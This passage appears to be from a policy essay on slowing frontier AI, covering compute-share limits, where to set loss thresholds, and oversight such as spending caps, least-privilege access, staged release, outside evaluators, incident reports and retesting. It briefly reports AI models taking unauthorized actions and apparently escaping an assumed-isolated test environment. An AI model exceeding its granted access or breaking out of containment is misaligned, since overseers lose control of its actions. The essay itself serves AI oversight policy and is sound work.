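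Another proposal would restrict research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the model and the data. The company would then classify the jobs and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. They admit their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but believe stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

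This rule would not require anyone to measure ability, but it too would become less restrictive as companies acquired more chips. If a company tripled its chips every year, 20% of them would provide as much research compute as 66% had a little over a year earlier. Limiting the amount of compute instead of the share would prevent that, but companies could still find better ways to use the same amount.

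### Where to put the number

A limit that is too low gives up benefits. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and science, and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the negotiations failed.

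A limit that allows too much capability gives false assurance. Suppose companies agree not to train models below a loss of 0.70, but a dangerous ability appears at 0.73. A company could then build a model with that ability while keeping the agreement, and customers and regulators may take its compliance as a sign of safety. Nobody can rule this out, because no one knows which abilities appear at which loss.

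The choice is harder because the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same reduction removes 22%. Pachocki lists this among the problems with his proposal.

A limit meant to mark where danger begins fails if the number is wrong. But Larsen and colleagues mainly want to slow AI down now, because they think alignment, security and society's readiness are all inadequate. Any limit that companies would otherwise soon cross is useful for that. Justifying such a limit takes much less evidence about what AI systems can do, but it depends on the case for slowing down, which many people reject.

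Lifting the limit also requires evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that people are unlikely to find a way soon. A milestone such as a better monitor is easier to check than safety, if the companies define it before they reach the limit.

### Oversight that needs no number

Some precautions limit the damage a system can do without requiring an estimate of its abilities. If a company gives an agent an account that holds $500 and cannot borrow, the agent can lose at most $500 from that account, however capable it is. The same reasoning supports giving an agent only the files, passwords and network connections its task requires.

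But software barriers rest on an inability argument too, because they assume the system cannot break them. OpenAI trusted that its test environment was isolated before its models reached Hugging Face. Leaving out the network cable is more dependable than using a firewall, and not granting access is more dependable than relying on a filter to block it.

Staged release means offering a model to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. The early stages reveal common problems, but they will probably miss uses that few people would think of, just as small teams testing a model before release probably would. They also help only if the company watches for misuse, because attackers won't report what they find. Amodei's November essay included a stricter version, in which Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

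Amodei wants a law requiring companies to give outside evaluators working inside the company roughly the access that employees have, which would let them examine models the public never sees. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and would let the government block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports all of this, but expects disputes over what to block because the science of risk assessment is immature.

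Even when evaluators have good access, the public may learn little. METR had to publish its October assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. But it had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether important findings depended on the missing material, so readers could at least see how much of its conclusion they had to take on trust.

Companies can use incident reports to respond to what models have done. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Some of the environments were still closed in September, awaiting manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic could close a faulty environment without first determining the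 upper limit of its models' abilities. Amodei would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, which would let other developers make the same repairs. Responding after an incident works for harms that people can survive and learn from, so it cannot replace precautions against a catastrophe.

Companies also have to retest old models, because a finished model stays the same while people find better ways to use it. If a company retests every 90 days, a new scaffold that appears at a random time will go untested for 45 days on average, so it makes sense to retest whenever a major new method comes out. Retesting GPT-4 Turbo with the Naptime scaffold would have shown how much better it could do at exploiting software flaws, which thousands of extra attempts with the old scaffold before release might not have shown.
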